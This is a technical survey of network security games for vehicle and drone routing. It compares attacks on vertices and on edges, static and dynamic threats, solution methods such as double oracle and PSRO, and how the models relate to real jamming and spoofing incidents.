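Recent theory has not removed this computational obstacle. *Modelling Network Resilience* (2026) proves that, in games about dividing a network, best replies are NP-hard to compute for both sides. It also notes that adding strategies one by one may take longer than polynomial time, even if it often works in practice. Best replies are equally hard to compute in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), but its restricted-table method comes close to the exact answer. On networks small enough to solve exactly, the defender's payoff differed from the exact value by 0.47% on average when both sides moved at once and by 0.43% when the defender committed first.

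Another approach uses neural networks to learn a strategy instead of computing exact best replies. The usual version is PSRO (Policy-Space Response Oracles), a double oracle method that learns its best replies by reinforcement learning. Zhuang, Meng and colleagues argue in *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* (2025) that the errors in these learned replies build up from round to round. Their method, TSO, adjusts both sides' strategies together, without best replies, to reduce a measure of how far they are from equilibrium. A neural network picks the traveller's path one intersection at a time and the police checkpoints one at a time, so the method doesn't have to list all the paths.

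On a graph of 16 vertices, with two million simulated games for each method, TSO took 19 minutes and PSRO took 88. The gap to equilibrium, which is the total the two sides could still gain by switching to their best replies, was 0.07 for TSO and 0.48 for PSRO. This game tests whether the method converges, since it has only 92 paths and 121 placements and an ordinary linear program would solve it exactly. On a graph of 64 vertices with two checkpoints and 22,500 placements, TSO again did far better than PSRO.

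Zhuang and colleagues ran their largest test on a graph of 10,000 vertices and 31,660 edges, where the traveller's path could have up to 100 edges. They trained TSO for four days and PSRO for about two weeks, then played the trained strategies against each other 1,000 times per pairing.

| Traveller's strategy | Success rate against TSO police | Success rates against PSRO or random police |
|---|---|---|
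| TSO | 75.0% | 99.4% to 99.8% |
| PSRO | 67.6% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Random (two versions) | 72.4% and 72.6% | 98.9% to 99.6% |

PSRO learned almost nothing useful, and its traveller did worse against TSO's police than a traveller who chose at random. Zhuang and colleagues compared win rates because they thought it impractical to calculate the gap to equilibrium at this size.

The police in this test have only one checkpoint, though, and every target is worth the same. One checkpoint cannot be in two places, so the traveller's risk is the sum of the checkpoint probabilities along the path, and the traveller's best reply is a shortest path. Apart from the limit of 100 edges, this is Washburn and Wood's game with certain detection, whose value is one over the size of the minimum cut. A planner can build the limit into the flow program by copying the network once for each step, which makes the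 program large but keeps it linear. A neural solver is worth running for four days only when the police have several checkpoints, and the tests with several checkpoints were much smaller. With two to five checkpoints and ten possible places for each, TSO's gap stayed between 0.031 and 0.039.

### What kind of graph to test on

All these comparisons depend on the test games, and randomly generated ones can mislead. *GUARD* (Krever, Černý and colleagues, 2025) presents benchmark games built from public data, including elephant movements in a Cameroonian national park and the hospitals, schools and power equipment of Manhattan's Chinatown. In these games, patrols travel over a map while attackers choose targets.

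Krever and colleagues first show why random payoffs make a poor test when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. If all payoffs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the defender commits first, she can expect 1 − 1/(n + 1) from the best of her n actions, which leaves almost nothing for randomising to improve. In the Chinatown game, by contrast, her best coverage used 14 strategies, her expected loss was 0.41, and the calculation took 14 minutes. When they kept the map and the schedules but randomised the values of the targets, one strategy was enough, her loss fell to 0.01, and the calculation took two minutes.

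In zero-sum games, random payoffs were instead the harder case. On the elephant map, equilibria in the full table used about 40% to 60% as many strategies as on random versions, and the double oracle usually converged faster. This is encouraging for strategy generation on real roads. It also suggests that the cost ratios for random graphs of 4 to 14 vertices may not hold for a city, although Banik and Bopardikar's edges have realistic lengths.

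Games built from real data can still be large. Krever and colleagues limited their ready-made games to between seven and nine time steps because the number of possible patrol paths grows so quickly with the length of the game that the payoff table becomes too large to compute.

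## Does the difference come from where the attack falls or from how long it lasts?

Banik and Bopardikar name two differences between their model and those in the 2017 and 2019 drone papers. Their attack unfolds over time on an edge, while they describe the attacks in the drone papers as "static and on vertices". Their model also allows different routes to overlap.

### What the drone papers assume

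Banik and Bopardikar's remark about overlap does not match the drone papers. In 2017, Sanjab and colleagues wrote that different paths might share danger points, and the 18 routes in their simulation often do. Routes 1, 2 and 3 all go from the warehouse to vertex 2 and then to vertex 5, so they share two edges and two danger points. Among any three routes on that graph, at least two share a vertex, because every route passes vertex 5 or vertex 6. The 2019 paper also allows shared danger points. Banik and Bopardikar may have been thinking of the rule that a route cannot visit the same vertex twice, but that rule does not stop different routes from sharing vertices.

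Sanjab and colleagues call their 2017 analysis static, and the word fits, because an attack is one random draw and the police then clear the route. The word fits their 2019 game less well, as they present it as a setting with repeated decisions, since a replacement drone may meet the same attacker. But each pass over a danger point is still a single draw, and neither player can act while the attack is under way, so the 2019 game is best described as a series of static attacks.

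| | Attack on a vertex | Attack on an edge |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Joseph; Boidot and colleagues; Sanjab and colleagues | Washburn and Wood; Černý and colleagues |
| Dynamic | A drone that hovers at a delivery point (example below) | Banik and Bopardikar |

Two models in the same row differ only in where the attack falls, and two in the same column differ only in how long it lasts. Banik and Bopardikar compare the top-left model with the bottom-right one, which differ in both.

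### Moving an attack between a vertex and an edge

A planner can turn any static attack on a vertex into a static attack on an edge by splitting the vertex into an entry and an exit joined by a one-way edge. Edges that led to the vertex now lead to the entry, and edges that left it now start at the exit. Every route through the vertex must cross the new edge, so an attack there hits the same routes with the same probability as before. She can also turn a static attack on an edge into one on a vertex by placing a new vertex in the middle of the edge. In both cases, she must set the success probability to zero wherever the attacker could not strike in the original model.

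*Hitting a Path* (Szeszlér, 2018) uses this splitting to prove that one bottleneck formula covers both kinds of attack. Its game is a little more general than the checkpoint game, because the attacker loses c for attacking a target and gains d if the vehicle is there. The value of the game is the largest (1 − Q)/P over all cuts, where P is the sum of 1/d over the cut's targets and Q is the sum of c/d. The exception is when the values of c are so high that the attacker does better by choosing the target where c is lowest.

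Suppose the vehicle can cross a river by either of two bridges, and a successful attack on either gains the attacker 60. Attacking the north bridge is free, and attacking the guarded south bridge costs 12. P is 1/30 and Q is 0.2, so the value is 24. The defender takes the south bridge 60% of the time, so the attacker expects 0.6 × 60 − 12 = 24 from attacking there and 0.4 × 60 = 24 from attacking the north bridge. The numbers would be the same if the targets were two villages instead of two bridges.

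On a two-way road, an attacker catches traffic in both directions. If a planner converts the road into two one-way edges, the attacker has two targets and can watch only one. Szeszlér showed that this conversion does no harm. If one route crosses the road from u to v and another from v to u, the defender can swap the remainders of the two routes, so that one vehicle continues from u, the other continues from v, and neither crosses the road. This works because the loss on a road does not depend on the rest of the route. A drone's loss does depend on it, and swapping remainders can make a drone reach a later danger point after a longer flight.

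Splitting a danger point leaves the drone game unchanged if the inner edge takes no time, because on every route the drone still reaches the danger point when it did before. The game is no easier to solve, since the loss still depends on the route the drone took to get there. Putting a new vertex on a drone's edge forces the planner to decide where along the edge the attack happens. Suppose an edge starts 10 minutes from the warehouse and takes 10 minutes to fly, attacks succeed half the time, and the police clear the route after a loss. An attack at the start of the edge adds 5 minutes to the average delivery time, and one at the end adds 10.

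Dynamic attacks can also fall on vertices. Suppose a drone must hover over a garden for three stages while it lowers a parcel, and someone nearby can jam it at any stage. The planner splits the garden into an entry vertex and an exit vertex and gives the edge between them three stages. The edge-game then applies unchanged, because its recursion needs only the number of stages and the four stage costs. With the stage costs used so far, and with ordinary running costs still due after a detection, the threat adds 47.6 to the hover's ordinary cost of 30. Unlike the length of a road, hovering time is partly the operator's choice. A faster winch that shortens the hover to two stages would cut the added cost to 35.

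### How many routes can avoid the attacker

Where the attack falls matters because a vertex can lie on many routes that have no edge in common. Suppose three parallel links lead from the origin to a hub and three more lead from the hub to the destination. If the vehicle chooses its links at random and attacks always succeed, an attacker who can strike one link catches the vehicle a third of the time, while one who can strike the hub catches it every time.

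When attacks always succeed, the attacker's chance of a hit is 1 divided by the largest number of routes that share no target, as in the checkpoint and ambush games. That number is the edge connectivity if the targets are edges and the vertex connectivity if they are vertices. By Menger's theorem, it equals the size of the smallest edge cut or vertex cut, respectively. The hub network has edge connectivity 3 and vertex connectivity 1.

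If no edge runs directly from origin to destination, vertex connectivity is never larger than edge connectivity, because routes with no vertex in common have no edge in common either. The two are equal on a two-way road map whose junctions are all three-way, since two routes through the same junction would need four roads there if they shared none. On such a map, an attacker who always succeeds gains nothing by attacking junctions instead of roads. The difference arises at junctions where four or more roads meet.

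In the drone graph of Sanjab and colleagues, vertices 5 and 6 are such hubs. The graph's vertex connectivity is 2 and its edge connectivity is 3. For a fuller comparison, suppose the vendor only wants to avoid losing the drone and each edge has the 2017 attack probability of the vertex it leads to.

| Attacks on the 2017 drone graph | Chance of a hit, one vertex attacked | Chance of a hit, one edge attacked |
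|---|---|---|
| Every attack succeeds | 50% | 33% |
| Published success probabilities | 20% | 9.5% |

With the published probabilities, moving the attacker from vertices to edges halves the vendor's risk, although he is just as good a shot. The bottleneck moves as well. The vertex attacker waits at 5 and 6, and the edge attacker watches the six edges that lead from them to 7, 8 and 9. (In the 2017 game itself, the attacker prefers vertices 7, 8 and 9 because he wants to cause delay.)

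A hub is worth attacking only if attacks there succeed often enough. In the network with three links on each side, an attacker who succeeds 90% of the time on a link succeeds only 30% of the time overall, but he would still rather attack a link than a well-guarded hub where he succeeds 20% of the time.

If an edge joins the origin directly to the destination, the vehicle can take it and avoid every vertex attack, but an edge attacker can still wait there. Szeszlér excludes this case from his vertex game, and Boidot and colleagues define vertex connectivity only for points that no edge joins directly. In the drone models, a direct edge would mean a flight that passes no danger point. Such a route is useful if the map is accurate, but the edge may exist only because the map is missing a danger point, such as a hill.

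### When the vehicle has a limited range

If routes can be any length, splitting vertices makes the two versions equally easy, since one maximum-flow calculation solves either. A limit on length, such as one set by a drone's battery, changes this. For example, three road segments lead one after another from origin to destination, each one edge long and each with a two-edge bypass. The attacker picks one edge, and the attack always succeeds if the vehicle uses that edge. A vehicle with unlimited range can choose with equal probability between two routes that share no edge, one using all the segments and the other all the bypasses, so its risk is 1/2.

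If the battery lasts for only four edges, the vehicle can use at most one bypass, so it crosses at least two of the three segments. An attacker who picks a segment at random therefore catches it with probability 2/3, and the defender can prevent the attacker from doing better by choosing at random which segment to bypass. An attacker who destroys edges in plain sight still needs to remove two of them to leave no route within range, so dividing 1 by the size of the smallest cut gives 1/2 instead of the correct 2/3.

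In *On Polynomial-Time Combinatorial Algorithms for Maximum L-Bounded Flow*, Altmanová, Kolman and Voborník (2019) credit Adámek and Koubek (1971) with discovering that the maximum flow and minimum cut can differ when route length is limited. If the limit counts edges, it does not make the hidden-attack game hard, because a linear program can still find the best mix of routes. The limit does make the visible attacker's problem hard, because he must destroy whole edges or vertices until no route within the limit remains.

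Baier, Erlebach and colleagues proved in *Length-Bounded Cuts and Flows* (2006) that it is NP-hard to find a cut guaranteed to be within about 14% of the smallest. This holds for path-length limits of four edges or more when the attacker removes edges, and of five or more when he removes vertices. Altmanová and colleagues list further differences, where n is the number of vertices and "of order" leaves out a constant factor.

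| Task under a limit on the number of edges | Vertices | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying all short routes: hard even to approximate | from a limit of 5 | from a limit of 4 |
| Finding the most short routes that share none of these: NP-hard | from a limit of 5 | from a limit of 6 |
| Largest known ratio of smallest cut to largest flow | of order √n | of order n^(2/3) |

Converting edges to vertices explains the step from 4 to 5 in the top row. The conversion turns every edge into a vertex and links two of these new vertices if a route can use the corresponding edges one after the other. A route of four edges then becomes a chain of four vertices between origin and destination, which has five edges. So if removing edges is hard at a limit of 4, removing vertices is hard at a limit of 5. In the next row the order is reversed, so neither removing vertices nor removing edges is harder for every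 task.

When roads differ in length, even this difference can disappear. In *On Short Paths Interdiction Problems*, Khachiyan, Boros and colleagues (2008) proved that it is NP-hard to approximate, within a factor of about 1.36, the number of one-way edges an attacker must remove to push the shortest route above a given length. The same bound holds for removing vertices. In *Improved Hardness for Cut, Interdiction, and Firefighter Problems*, Lee (2016) proved a stronger result for length-bounded cuts: no constant factor is achievable if the Unique Games Conjecture, a widely used assumption, is true. Lee's bound matches the best known method up to a constant for vertices and for one-way edges, so the remaining uncertainty concerns edges that allow travel both ways.

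### What a longer attack adds

A longer attack lets both players act after it has begun, but length alone does not distinguish the edge-game from a static attack. The table compares the same two options as before, a direct edge of six stages and a route with two legs of three stages each. It gives the cost that the threat adds to ordinary travel under three assumptions about the countermeasure.

| Countermeasure | Added cost, three-stage leg attacked | Added cost, six-stage edge attacked | Chance that the defender goes direct | Added cost at the best mix |
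|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 360 | 33% | 120 |
| Stops an attack for one stage | 60 | 120 | 33% | 40 |
| Stops an attack for good | 47.6 | 78.2 | 38% | 29.6 |

With no countermeasure, the attacker attacks in all six stages and does 60 units of damage each time, so a static model with a single loss of 360 describes the edge accurately. If the countermeasure stops an attack only for the current stage, each stage is a separate game, and the defender uses the countermeasure in every stage, losing 20 each time. A static model with a loss of 20 per stage would also give the right answer.

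Only the last row shows a new effect. The risk of losing the remaining stages deters the attacker, so the six-stage edge costs 1.6 times as much as the three-stage leg instead of twice as much.

This affects the cost much more than the route. A planner who assumed that damage was proportional to length would send the vehicle on the direct route a third of the time. In the true edge-game, the attacker would then wait on the two-leg route, and the threat would add 31.7 on average instead of 29.6. If she ignored length and treated every edge as equally dangerous, she would split the trips evenly, and the threat would add 39.1.

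The edge-game also separates the cost of using the countermeasure from the damage done by undetected attacks. On an attacked six-stage edge, the threat adds 78.2 to the cost in equilibrium, about 58 from the countermeasure and about 20 from damage. The defender catches the attacker on roughly 64% of trips. A static model treats the whole amount as damage, which could lead a planner to spend money on armour when a cheaper detector would help more. Halving the extra cost of using the countermeasure lowers the added cost from 78.2 to 45.6, while halving the damage from an undetected attack lowers it only to 64.4.

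The route-level game treats the threat cost of an edge the same way as a static loss. The hub network shows how place and duration combine if we compare a version where the vehicle is exposed for three stages on each link with one where it is exposed for three stages while it waits at the hub.

| Cost added by the threat | Attack on one link | Attack at the hub |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 60 | 180 |
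| Countermeasure stops the attack for good | 15.9 | 47.6 |

Moving the attack to the hub triples the added cost in both rows, and the countermeasure divides it by 3.8 in both columns. The effects multiply because all targets have the same number of stages. The attack's location determines how often the vehicle meets the attacker, and its duration determines how much each meeting adds to the cost. Location and duration matter about equally on this network, but location would matter far more on a network with ten parallel links on each side and not at all on a network with a single road.

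### The same road in more pieces

The separation depends on how the planner divides roads into edges. In a static model, dividing a road into two edges has no effect as long as an attack on either half has the same chance of success as an attack on the whole. In the edge-game, each division lowers the cost, as marking a vertex halfway along the direct route did, because the attacker may attack only one of the pieces. The table shows how much the cost falls on a six-stage road.

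| Edges on the road | Stages per edge | Cost with one edge attacked, 2020 rule | Cost if travel after a detection still counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 127.8 | 138.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 103.9 | 107.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 93.3 | 95.0 |
| 6 | 1 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

The vehicle, the distance and the countermeasure are the same in every row. In the last column, the threat adds 78.2 in the first row and 20 in the last, a larger difference than the hub made. A planner who compared a danger point with an edge drawn in several pieces might attribute a reduction to where the attack falls when it came from how she drew the edge.

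The 103.9 figure applies only if the attacker cannot follow the vehicle past the midpoint. If the attacker can, and a single detection stops them for good, the game still has six stages and the cost is 127.8, regardless of how many vertices the map shows.

Boidot and colleagues met a similar problem in open country. They had previously divided the terrain into fixed tiles, with an ambush covering one tile, and found that the best strategies could vary greatly with where the tiling began. In their 2016 paper, they scatter possible ambush points over the terrain and give each a circle of radius R. The vehicle is in danger when it enters the circle, whichever edges it is using. They prove that, for certain kinds of graph, the game's value approaches that of the game on the real terrain as the number of vertices grows.

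The same idea works on a road if the attacker can choose any stretch of three consecutive stages, wherever the vertices are. If travel still counts after a detection, the six-stage road then costs 107.6 whether the planner draws it as one edge, two or six. *Layered Graph Security Games* takes a related approach to patrols and intruders. Both players choose a path through the graph, and their payoffs depend on how close the two paths come, so the modeller does not have to decide in advance whether they meet at a vertex or on an edge.

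## What if the attacker can watch, hide or strike again?

In most of the games so far, the attacker chose where to attack before the vehicle set out, and a single detection ended the attack. Several models each drop one of these assumptions, and the defender's best policy changes with each, sometimes in opposite directions.

### An ambusher who follows the vehicle

Suppose two bridges, one north and one south, lead from the origin to a guarded square. Two streets, also north and south, lead from the square to the destination. An ambush on a bridge or a street always succeeds, and the square is safe. Under the one-toss plan, the defender tosses a coin at the start to choose north or south and keeps to that side all the way. Under the two-toss plan, she tosses again at the square to choose the street.

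Both plans use every bridge and every street half the time, so an attacker who commits to one place in advance catches her half the time under either. An attacker who sees which bridge she takes before he sets his ambush catches her every time under the one-toss plan, because the bridge reveals the street, but still only half the time under the two-toss plan. A flow program returns only the frequencies, so its output is the same for both plans. She could also draw the whole route in advance, provided that all four combinations were equally likely, so that her position would not reveal her next move.

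In the multi-stage part of his thesis, Joseph studied an ambusher who sees where the vehicle is at every vertex. The planner then picks the vehicle's next vertex at the same time as the ambusher picks a vertex to ambush. In one version, the ambusher has a new ambush at every step, as when separate units wait along the way and radio the convoy's position ahead. In another, he has one ambush for the whole trip and may save it for later.

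Joseph solves these games backwards from the destination. Let V_j be the chance that the ambusher still catches a vehicle that has reached vertex j. In the version with one ambush, the table at each vertex has a row for every next vertex and a column for every place to ambush, plus a column for waiting. The entry is 1 if he ambushes the vertex the vehicle moves to, 0 if he ambushes a different one, and V_j if he waits and the vehicle moves to j.

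His test network has three columns of three vertices between the origin and the destination. Each move goes one column forward and at most one row up or down. The table compares his solution with two simpler plans, whose figures follow from the rules of the game. In "Keep tossing", she starts in a random row. From an outer row, she stays or moves to the middle with equal probability, and from the middle, she moves to either outer row with equal probability.

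| Defender's plan | Caught if he commits in advance | Caught if he watches |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a row and stay in it | 33% | 100% |
| Keep tossing | 33% | 50% |
| Joseph's solution for one ambush | 47% | 47% |

Joseph's solution protects against an attacker who can watch the vehicle by favouring the middle row at the start, where the vehicle has three possible next moves instead of two. This makes the vehicle easier to catch for an attacker who cannot see it and simply waits in the middle.

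With a fresh ambush at every step, the chance of an ambush on this network is 79.5%. If the convoy can drive on after each ambush, it should expect 1.2 of them. Joseph also found that when a successful ambush ends the trip, the vehicle should lean towards the more dangerous of two next vertices. It should go to vertex 1 with probability

(1 − V_2) / (2 − V_1 − V_2).

On the grid, a vehicle in the top row of the first column chooses between the top of the second column, where the later risk is 1/2, and the middle, where it is 1/3. Under the formula, it goes to the top with probability 4/7, and its total risk is 71%. If it chose between them evenly, the ambusher could raise that risk to 75% by waiting in the middle. He prefers the middle because a vehicle that gets there safely is harder to catch later.

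In Joseph's last version, the loss from an ambush equals the number of steps the ambusher has had to prepare it, counted from his decision to the vehicle's arrival. Joseph reports an expected loss of 1.5 on the grid, but the defender can do better. Joseph's solution sends three trips out of four through the middle of the second column, so an ambusher who commits to that vertex at the outset, two steps ahead, gets 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. If the defender keeps tossing instead, he can get no more than 1. He can always get 1 by picking a vertex in the last column at random before she leaves (3 × 1/3), so the true value is 1.

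The error comes from the usual method of working backwards, which chooses each move as if the ambusher had not yet decided. Here, he may have decided several steps ago, and she cannot see it. The version with a single ambush of fixed strength does not have this problem, because the ambusher never gains by committing early.

### An attack that survives detection

Banik extends the edge-game so that disabling the attack takes a fixed number of detections. A defender might want more than one detection before acting, since her detector can be wrong about who is hostile.

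Let V be the expected cost of the remaining stages if the count of detections stays the same, and W the cost if it goes up by one. With the stage costs used earlier, the table becomes:

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 30 + W | 30 + V |
| Do not defend | 70 + V | 10 + V |

After the final detection, W is just the ordinary travel cost of 10 per remaining stage. A detection now costs the attacker only V − W, so this difference replaces V in the old formulas. The defender defends with probability 60/(60 + V − W), the attacker attacks with probability 20/(60 + V − W), and the cost of the current stage and all later ones is 10 + V + 1200/(60 + V − W). These are the results for an edge of six stages:

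| Detections needed | Cost added by the threat | Chance of defending in first stage | Chance of attacking in first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.2 | 47% | 16% |
| 2 | 105.7 | 73% | 24% |
| 3 | 116.1 | 89% | 30% |
| 6 or more | 120 | 100% | 33% or more |

Requiring a second detection adds 27.5 to the cost, and all further ones together add 14.3. When at least as many detections are needed as the edge has stages, the countermeasure in effect stops an attack for one stage only, and the defender again keeps it on throughout, so no attack goes undetected. This explains Banik's observation that the damage from an undetected attack stops affecting the value when many detections are needed.

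Banik's formulas imply that the attacker attacks more often when more detections are needed, although he writes that the attacker attacks less often. The formulas keep the two probabilities in a fixed ratio, here three to one, so both rise together. On the map with one direct edge and one two-leg route, needing two detections instead of one lowers the chance of going direct only from 38% to 36%.

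### An attack the defender cannot see

In Banik's next variation, the defender does not find out whether an attack took place if she leaves the countermeasure off. The attacker sees everything, but once he starts he must continue until she catches him or the edge ends. Banik's example is a fake vehicle that the attacker inserts into the data the defender receives. If the vehicle kept appearing and vanishing, she would know someone was tampering.

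On an edge with two stages, the game comes down to when each side first acts:

| | Attack from stage 1 | Start in stage 2 | Never attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend in stage 1 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| First defend in stage 2 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Never defend | 140 | 80 | 20 |

If she defends in stage 1 and finds nothing, she knows no attack is under way, and an ordinary one-stage game worth 30 remains. That gives the 60s in the top row. The thesis prints the first entry as 30 plus 70, apparently a mistake for 30 plus 10, since an immediate attack would otherwise always be worth at least 100. Her best mix is to defend in stage 1 with probability 3/4 and in stage 2 otherwise. The value is then 55, the same as when she could see every move.

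Banik solves the game on longer edges as a linear program and finds the same agreement. This is because the defender's schedule never depended on attacks she failed to detect, so she can follow it here too and guarantee the same cost.

In the original game, the attacker attacks with probability 21% when three stages are left, 25% when two are left and 33% when one is left. Now he needs an attack to be *in progress* with those probabilities. As long as the defender has not yet defended, he starts an attack in the first stage with probability 21%. If he has not started by the second stage, he starts then with probability 5%, and if he still has not started by the last, he starts with probability 11%. Having to continue an attack does not disadvantage him, because his attack probability rises towards the end anyway.

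Banik reports that the defender's policy changes too, and that when the mobility cost is above zero, her chance of defending in the first stage stops falling as the edge gets longer. The small cases do not support this. With the costs used here, her chance of defending in the first stage is 75% on a two-stage edge and 63% on a three-stage one, the same as with full information.

### A stranger who may be harmless

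The defender may not know whether the car ahead belongs to an attacker or a commuter. In another chapter, Banik assumes that the defender has a classifier, a program that estimates the chance ρ that the other party turns hostile in the current stage. Once hostile, the party stays hostile. Both sides know ρ, and from the next stage on both know whether the party has turned hostile, even if it has not attacked. This last assumption favors the defender.

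In each stage, the expected cost is ρ times the entry for a hostile party plus 1 − ρ times the entry for a harmless one. If ρ is below the attack probability from the ordinary edge-game, she leaves the countermeasure off, because even a hostile party that always attacks would not make attacks likely enough to justify it. If ρ is above that threshold, she defends exactly as often as against a known enemy, however large ρ is.

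That threshold rises towards the end of the edge. The table assumes ρ = 20% and a party that has not yet turned hostile. It also counts ordinary travel after a detection, which Banik allows as an option.

| Stages left | Threshold for ρ | Chance of defending, known enemy | Chance of defending, ρ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16% | 47% | 47% |
| 5 | 17% | 51% | 51% |
| 4 | 19% | 56% | 56% |
| 3 | 21% | 63% | 0 |
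| 2 | 25% | 75% | 0 |
| 1 | 33% | 100% | 0 |

Against a doubtful stranger, then, she checks early or not at all.

The threat remains large even when the other party may not be hostile. On a six-stage edge, the threat adds 78.2 when the other party is certainly hostile, 77.9 when ρ is 30%, 74.0 when ρ is 20% and 48.0 when ρ is 10%. Because ρ is the chance that the party turns hostile in each stage, at 20% he does so at some point on 74% of trips. A hostile party is also more likely to attack when the defender is unsure of him. At ρ = 20%, a party that turns hostile in the first stage attacks with probability 78%.

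Players in Banik's model don't learn from behaviour, because the classifier supplies ρ from outside. In *Deceptive Path Planning* (2025), by contrast, an opponent watches a traveller who is heading for one of two goals and keeps the true one secret. The opponent starts with a probability for each goal and revises it by Bayes' rule after every edge the traveller takes, while dividing resources between the goals. A detour may therefore be worth its extra length if it misleads the opponent. A hostile car could similarly mislead a defender who updated her beliefs by driving politely for a while, but Banik's model cannot represent this.

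### Opponents who move

Some opponents patrol or pursue. In *Safe Navigation in Adversarial Environments*, Keidar and Agmon consider a robot that must reach one of several safe vertices while a pursuer moves over the same graph. The pursuer captures the robot if both are on the same vertex at the same time. The paper covers cases where the players know nothing about each other's position, where they know the starting positions, and where a player sees the opponent whenever the opponent's vertex is visible from its own.

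They argue that an exact mixed equilibrium is infeasible to find here because the game has no fixed length and every time step poses a new problem. Instead, they score pairs of robot and pursuer positions. Pairs in which the robot is safe or captured get fixed scores, and they then work backwards, scoring each earlier pair from the pairs that can follow it. A cautious robot uses the worst of those scores, a bold one the best, and a neutral one the average. Combining the scores for all the pursuer's positions gives each vertex a utility, and the robot chooses its next vertex at random, favouring those with higher utility.

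The robot calculates the scores before it leaves, so when it sees the pursuer it only has to combine them differently. Keidar and Agmon report that such updates significantly raise its chance of arriving. The computation grows with the square of the number of vertices, so a map of 500 vertices has 250,000 pairs, which is easily manageable. The utilities rank the next moves by safety but do not give the probability of capture.

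In *Layered Graph Security Games*, both sides move and neither sees the other until they meet. The model has one copy of the map for each time step, so a route through the copies records both where a player is and when. Such an unseen patrol reverses the advice for the bridges and streets. Suppose the patrol drives along the north side or the south side, each with probability 1/2, and reaches the bridge and then the street at the same times as the vehicle. The patrol catches her half the time under the one-toss plan. It catches her three times out of four under the two-toss plan, because she escapes only if both tosses put her on the side away from the patrol.

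| Opponent | Caught, one-toss plan | Caught, two-toss plan |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to one place in advance | 50% | 50% |
| Watches, then ambushes once | 100% | 50% |
| Unseen patrol on one side | 50% | 75% |

A driver who has crossed the north bridge safely knows that the patrol is on the south side and should stay north, so her best choice at the square depends on how she got there. A program that learns one fixed set of probabilities per vertex therefore cannot represent the one-toss plan.

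The difference disappears if the patrol can fine her repeatedly and the fines add up. Both plans then cost one fine on average, and a single linear program of moderate size solves the game. If one capture ends the trip, it is NP-hard to find either an equilibrium or a best reply to a known mix of opposing routes.

### What survives on a real map

Most of the watching and hiding games take little computation to solve. Joseph solves one small linear program per vertex, and his version with preparation time took 1.22 seconds on the Cambridge map of 50 intersections. He first had to remove some roads so that the rest all pointed one way, because the method works backwards through the map and has no clear order to follow if the vehicle can drive in circles. He suggests recording the stage as well as the place, which would allow any map but require a larger calculation. Banik's edge-game with several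 detections needs one two-by-two table for each combination of stages left and detections left.

The game is harder to solve when both players move and neither can see the other. *Layered Graph Security Games* uses the double oracle for the version that ends with one capture, and finds each best reply with an integer program. On a map of Lower Manhattan with 87 vertices, the double oracle succeeded where solving the full game at once did not succeed within six hours, even for modest time horizons. Stopping each search for a best reply after one second made the double oracle up to about three times faster and hardly changed the number of routes it needed.

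The size of the map alone does not decide how hard a game is to solve. The largest map, of Bakhmut in Ukraine, has 721 vertices, and the travellers make supply runs to three points at the front. The two sides start far apart, so the early moves matter little. In a park in New York State, some games became easier to solve when the players had more time, because a place of great value came within reach and the intruder nearly always went there. On a small artificial grid, running times rose sharply when the traveller gained by staying out as long as possible, since he then had to be unpredictable throughout.

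Samanta, Kimura and colleagues (2026) give up exactness for speed in *MLN-EIGS*. Here the defender is the pursuer, and police units try to intercept a criminal before he reaches an exit. The method also copies the road map for every time step, but the roads and their travel times stay the same and only the players move. The police commit to a mix of patrols, and the criminal responds with the route most likely to get him out.

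To find that route quickly, Samanta and colleagues assume that interceptions at different places are independent. The escape probability is then a product and its logarithm is a sum, so an ordinary shortest-path algorithm finds the best route. The assumption can be badly wrong when one police unit covers several places on the same trip. With the patrol on one side of the river, taking the north bridge and then north street succeeds half the time, while taking the north bridge and then south street never succeeds. The product gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for both routes.

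Finding the best police plan is NP-hard, so a greedy rule sends a unit to the nearest uncovered point on a criminal route. The rule comes with no guarantee of how close its plan is to the best one.

They compared their method with an exact one on a map of central Kolkata with 461 vertices, in 25 test cases with four police units. In 13 cases the criminal could not reach an exit in time, which leaves 12 useful comparisons. Their method took 0.3 to 3.2 seconds, and the exact one took 2 to 15. Their method matched the exact interception probability in seven cases and fell short by 0.09 to 0.39 in the other five. In the worst of these, the exact plan always catches the criminal, while the interception probability calculated for their plan is 61.5%.

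Samanta and colleagues call the results close to exact, but their results table raises doubts. Two pairs of cases list identical settings and running times but different probabilities for the quick method, 0.615 and 1 in one pair and 0.792 and 1 in the other. The gain in speed is plausible because the method computes shortest paths instead of solving integer programs, though the loss in quality is uncertain until someone repeats the tests.

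## How far do these results carry over to real drones and autonomous vehicles?

Most of the results so far come from calculations and simulations with assumed costs. To use them for a real vehicle, a planner has to decide whether to model each threat as an attack on a vertex or on an edge, and quantify it.

### Matching threats to the graph

A shooter with a clear view from a hill or a roof threatens a drone only for the few seconds it takes to pass, and a single shot decides the outcome, so a danger point is a good model. Jamming drowns out the signals a vehicle relies on, and spoofing replaces them with false ones, so that a satellite-navigation receiver, for example, calculates the wrong position. Either can continue for as long as the vehicle is in range, so an attack on an edge is a suitable model, and the time in range gives the number of stages.

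| Threat | Place in the graph | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Line of sight from high ground | Vertex | Static |
| Line of sight to a hovering drone | Vertex split into entry and exit | Dynamic |
| Jamming or spoofing along a stretch | Edge | Dynamic |
| False messages between vehicles | Edge | Dynamic |
| False data about roads and closures | The graph itself | Before departure |

Such interference lasted 40 minutes in one exercise in Norway, according to TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying into the sea*. The organisers of Jammertest, an annual event that tests how equipment copes with disrupted satellite signals, fed false tracks to the helicopter's GPS.

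Outside exercises, the recent cases mostly involve aircraft. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, a November 2026 post by the US government's audit office, mentions several cyberattacks over the years, including spoofing and jamming, that delayed flights and put airport safety at risk. Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*, covers Lithuania's account of how Moscow steers Ukrainian drones onto allied territory, and the news site C4ISRNet files the article under spoofing. This case is closest to the models because the target is a drone and the opponent wants to change where it goes.

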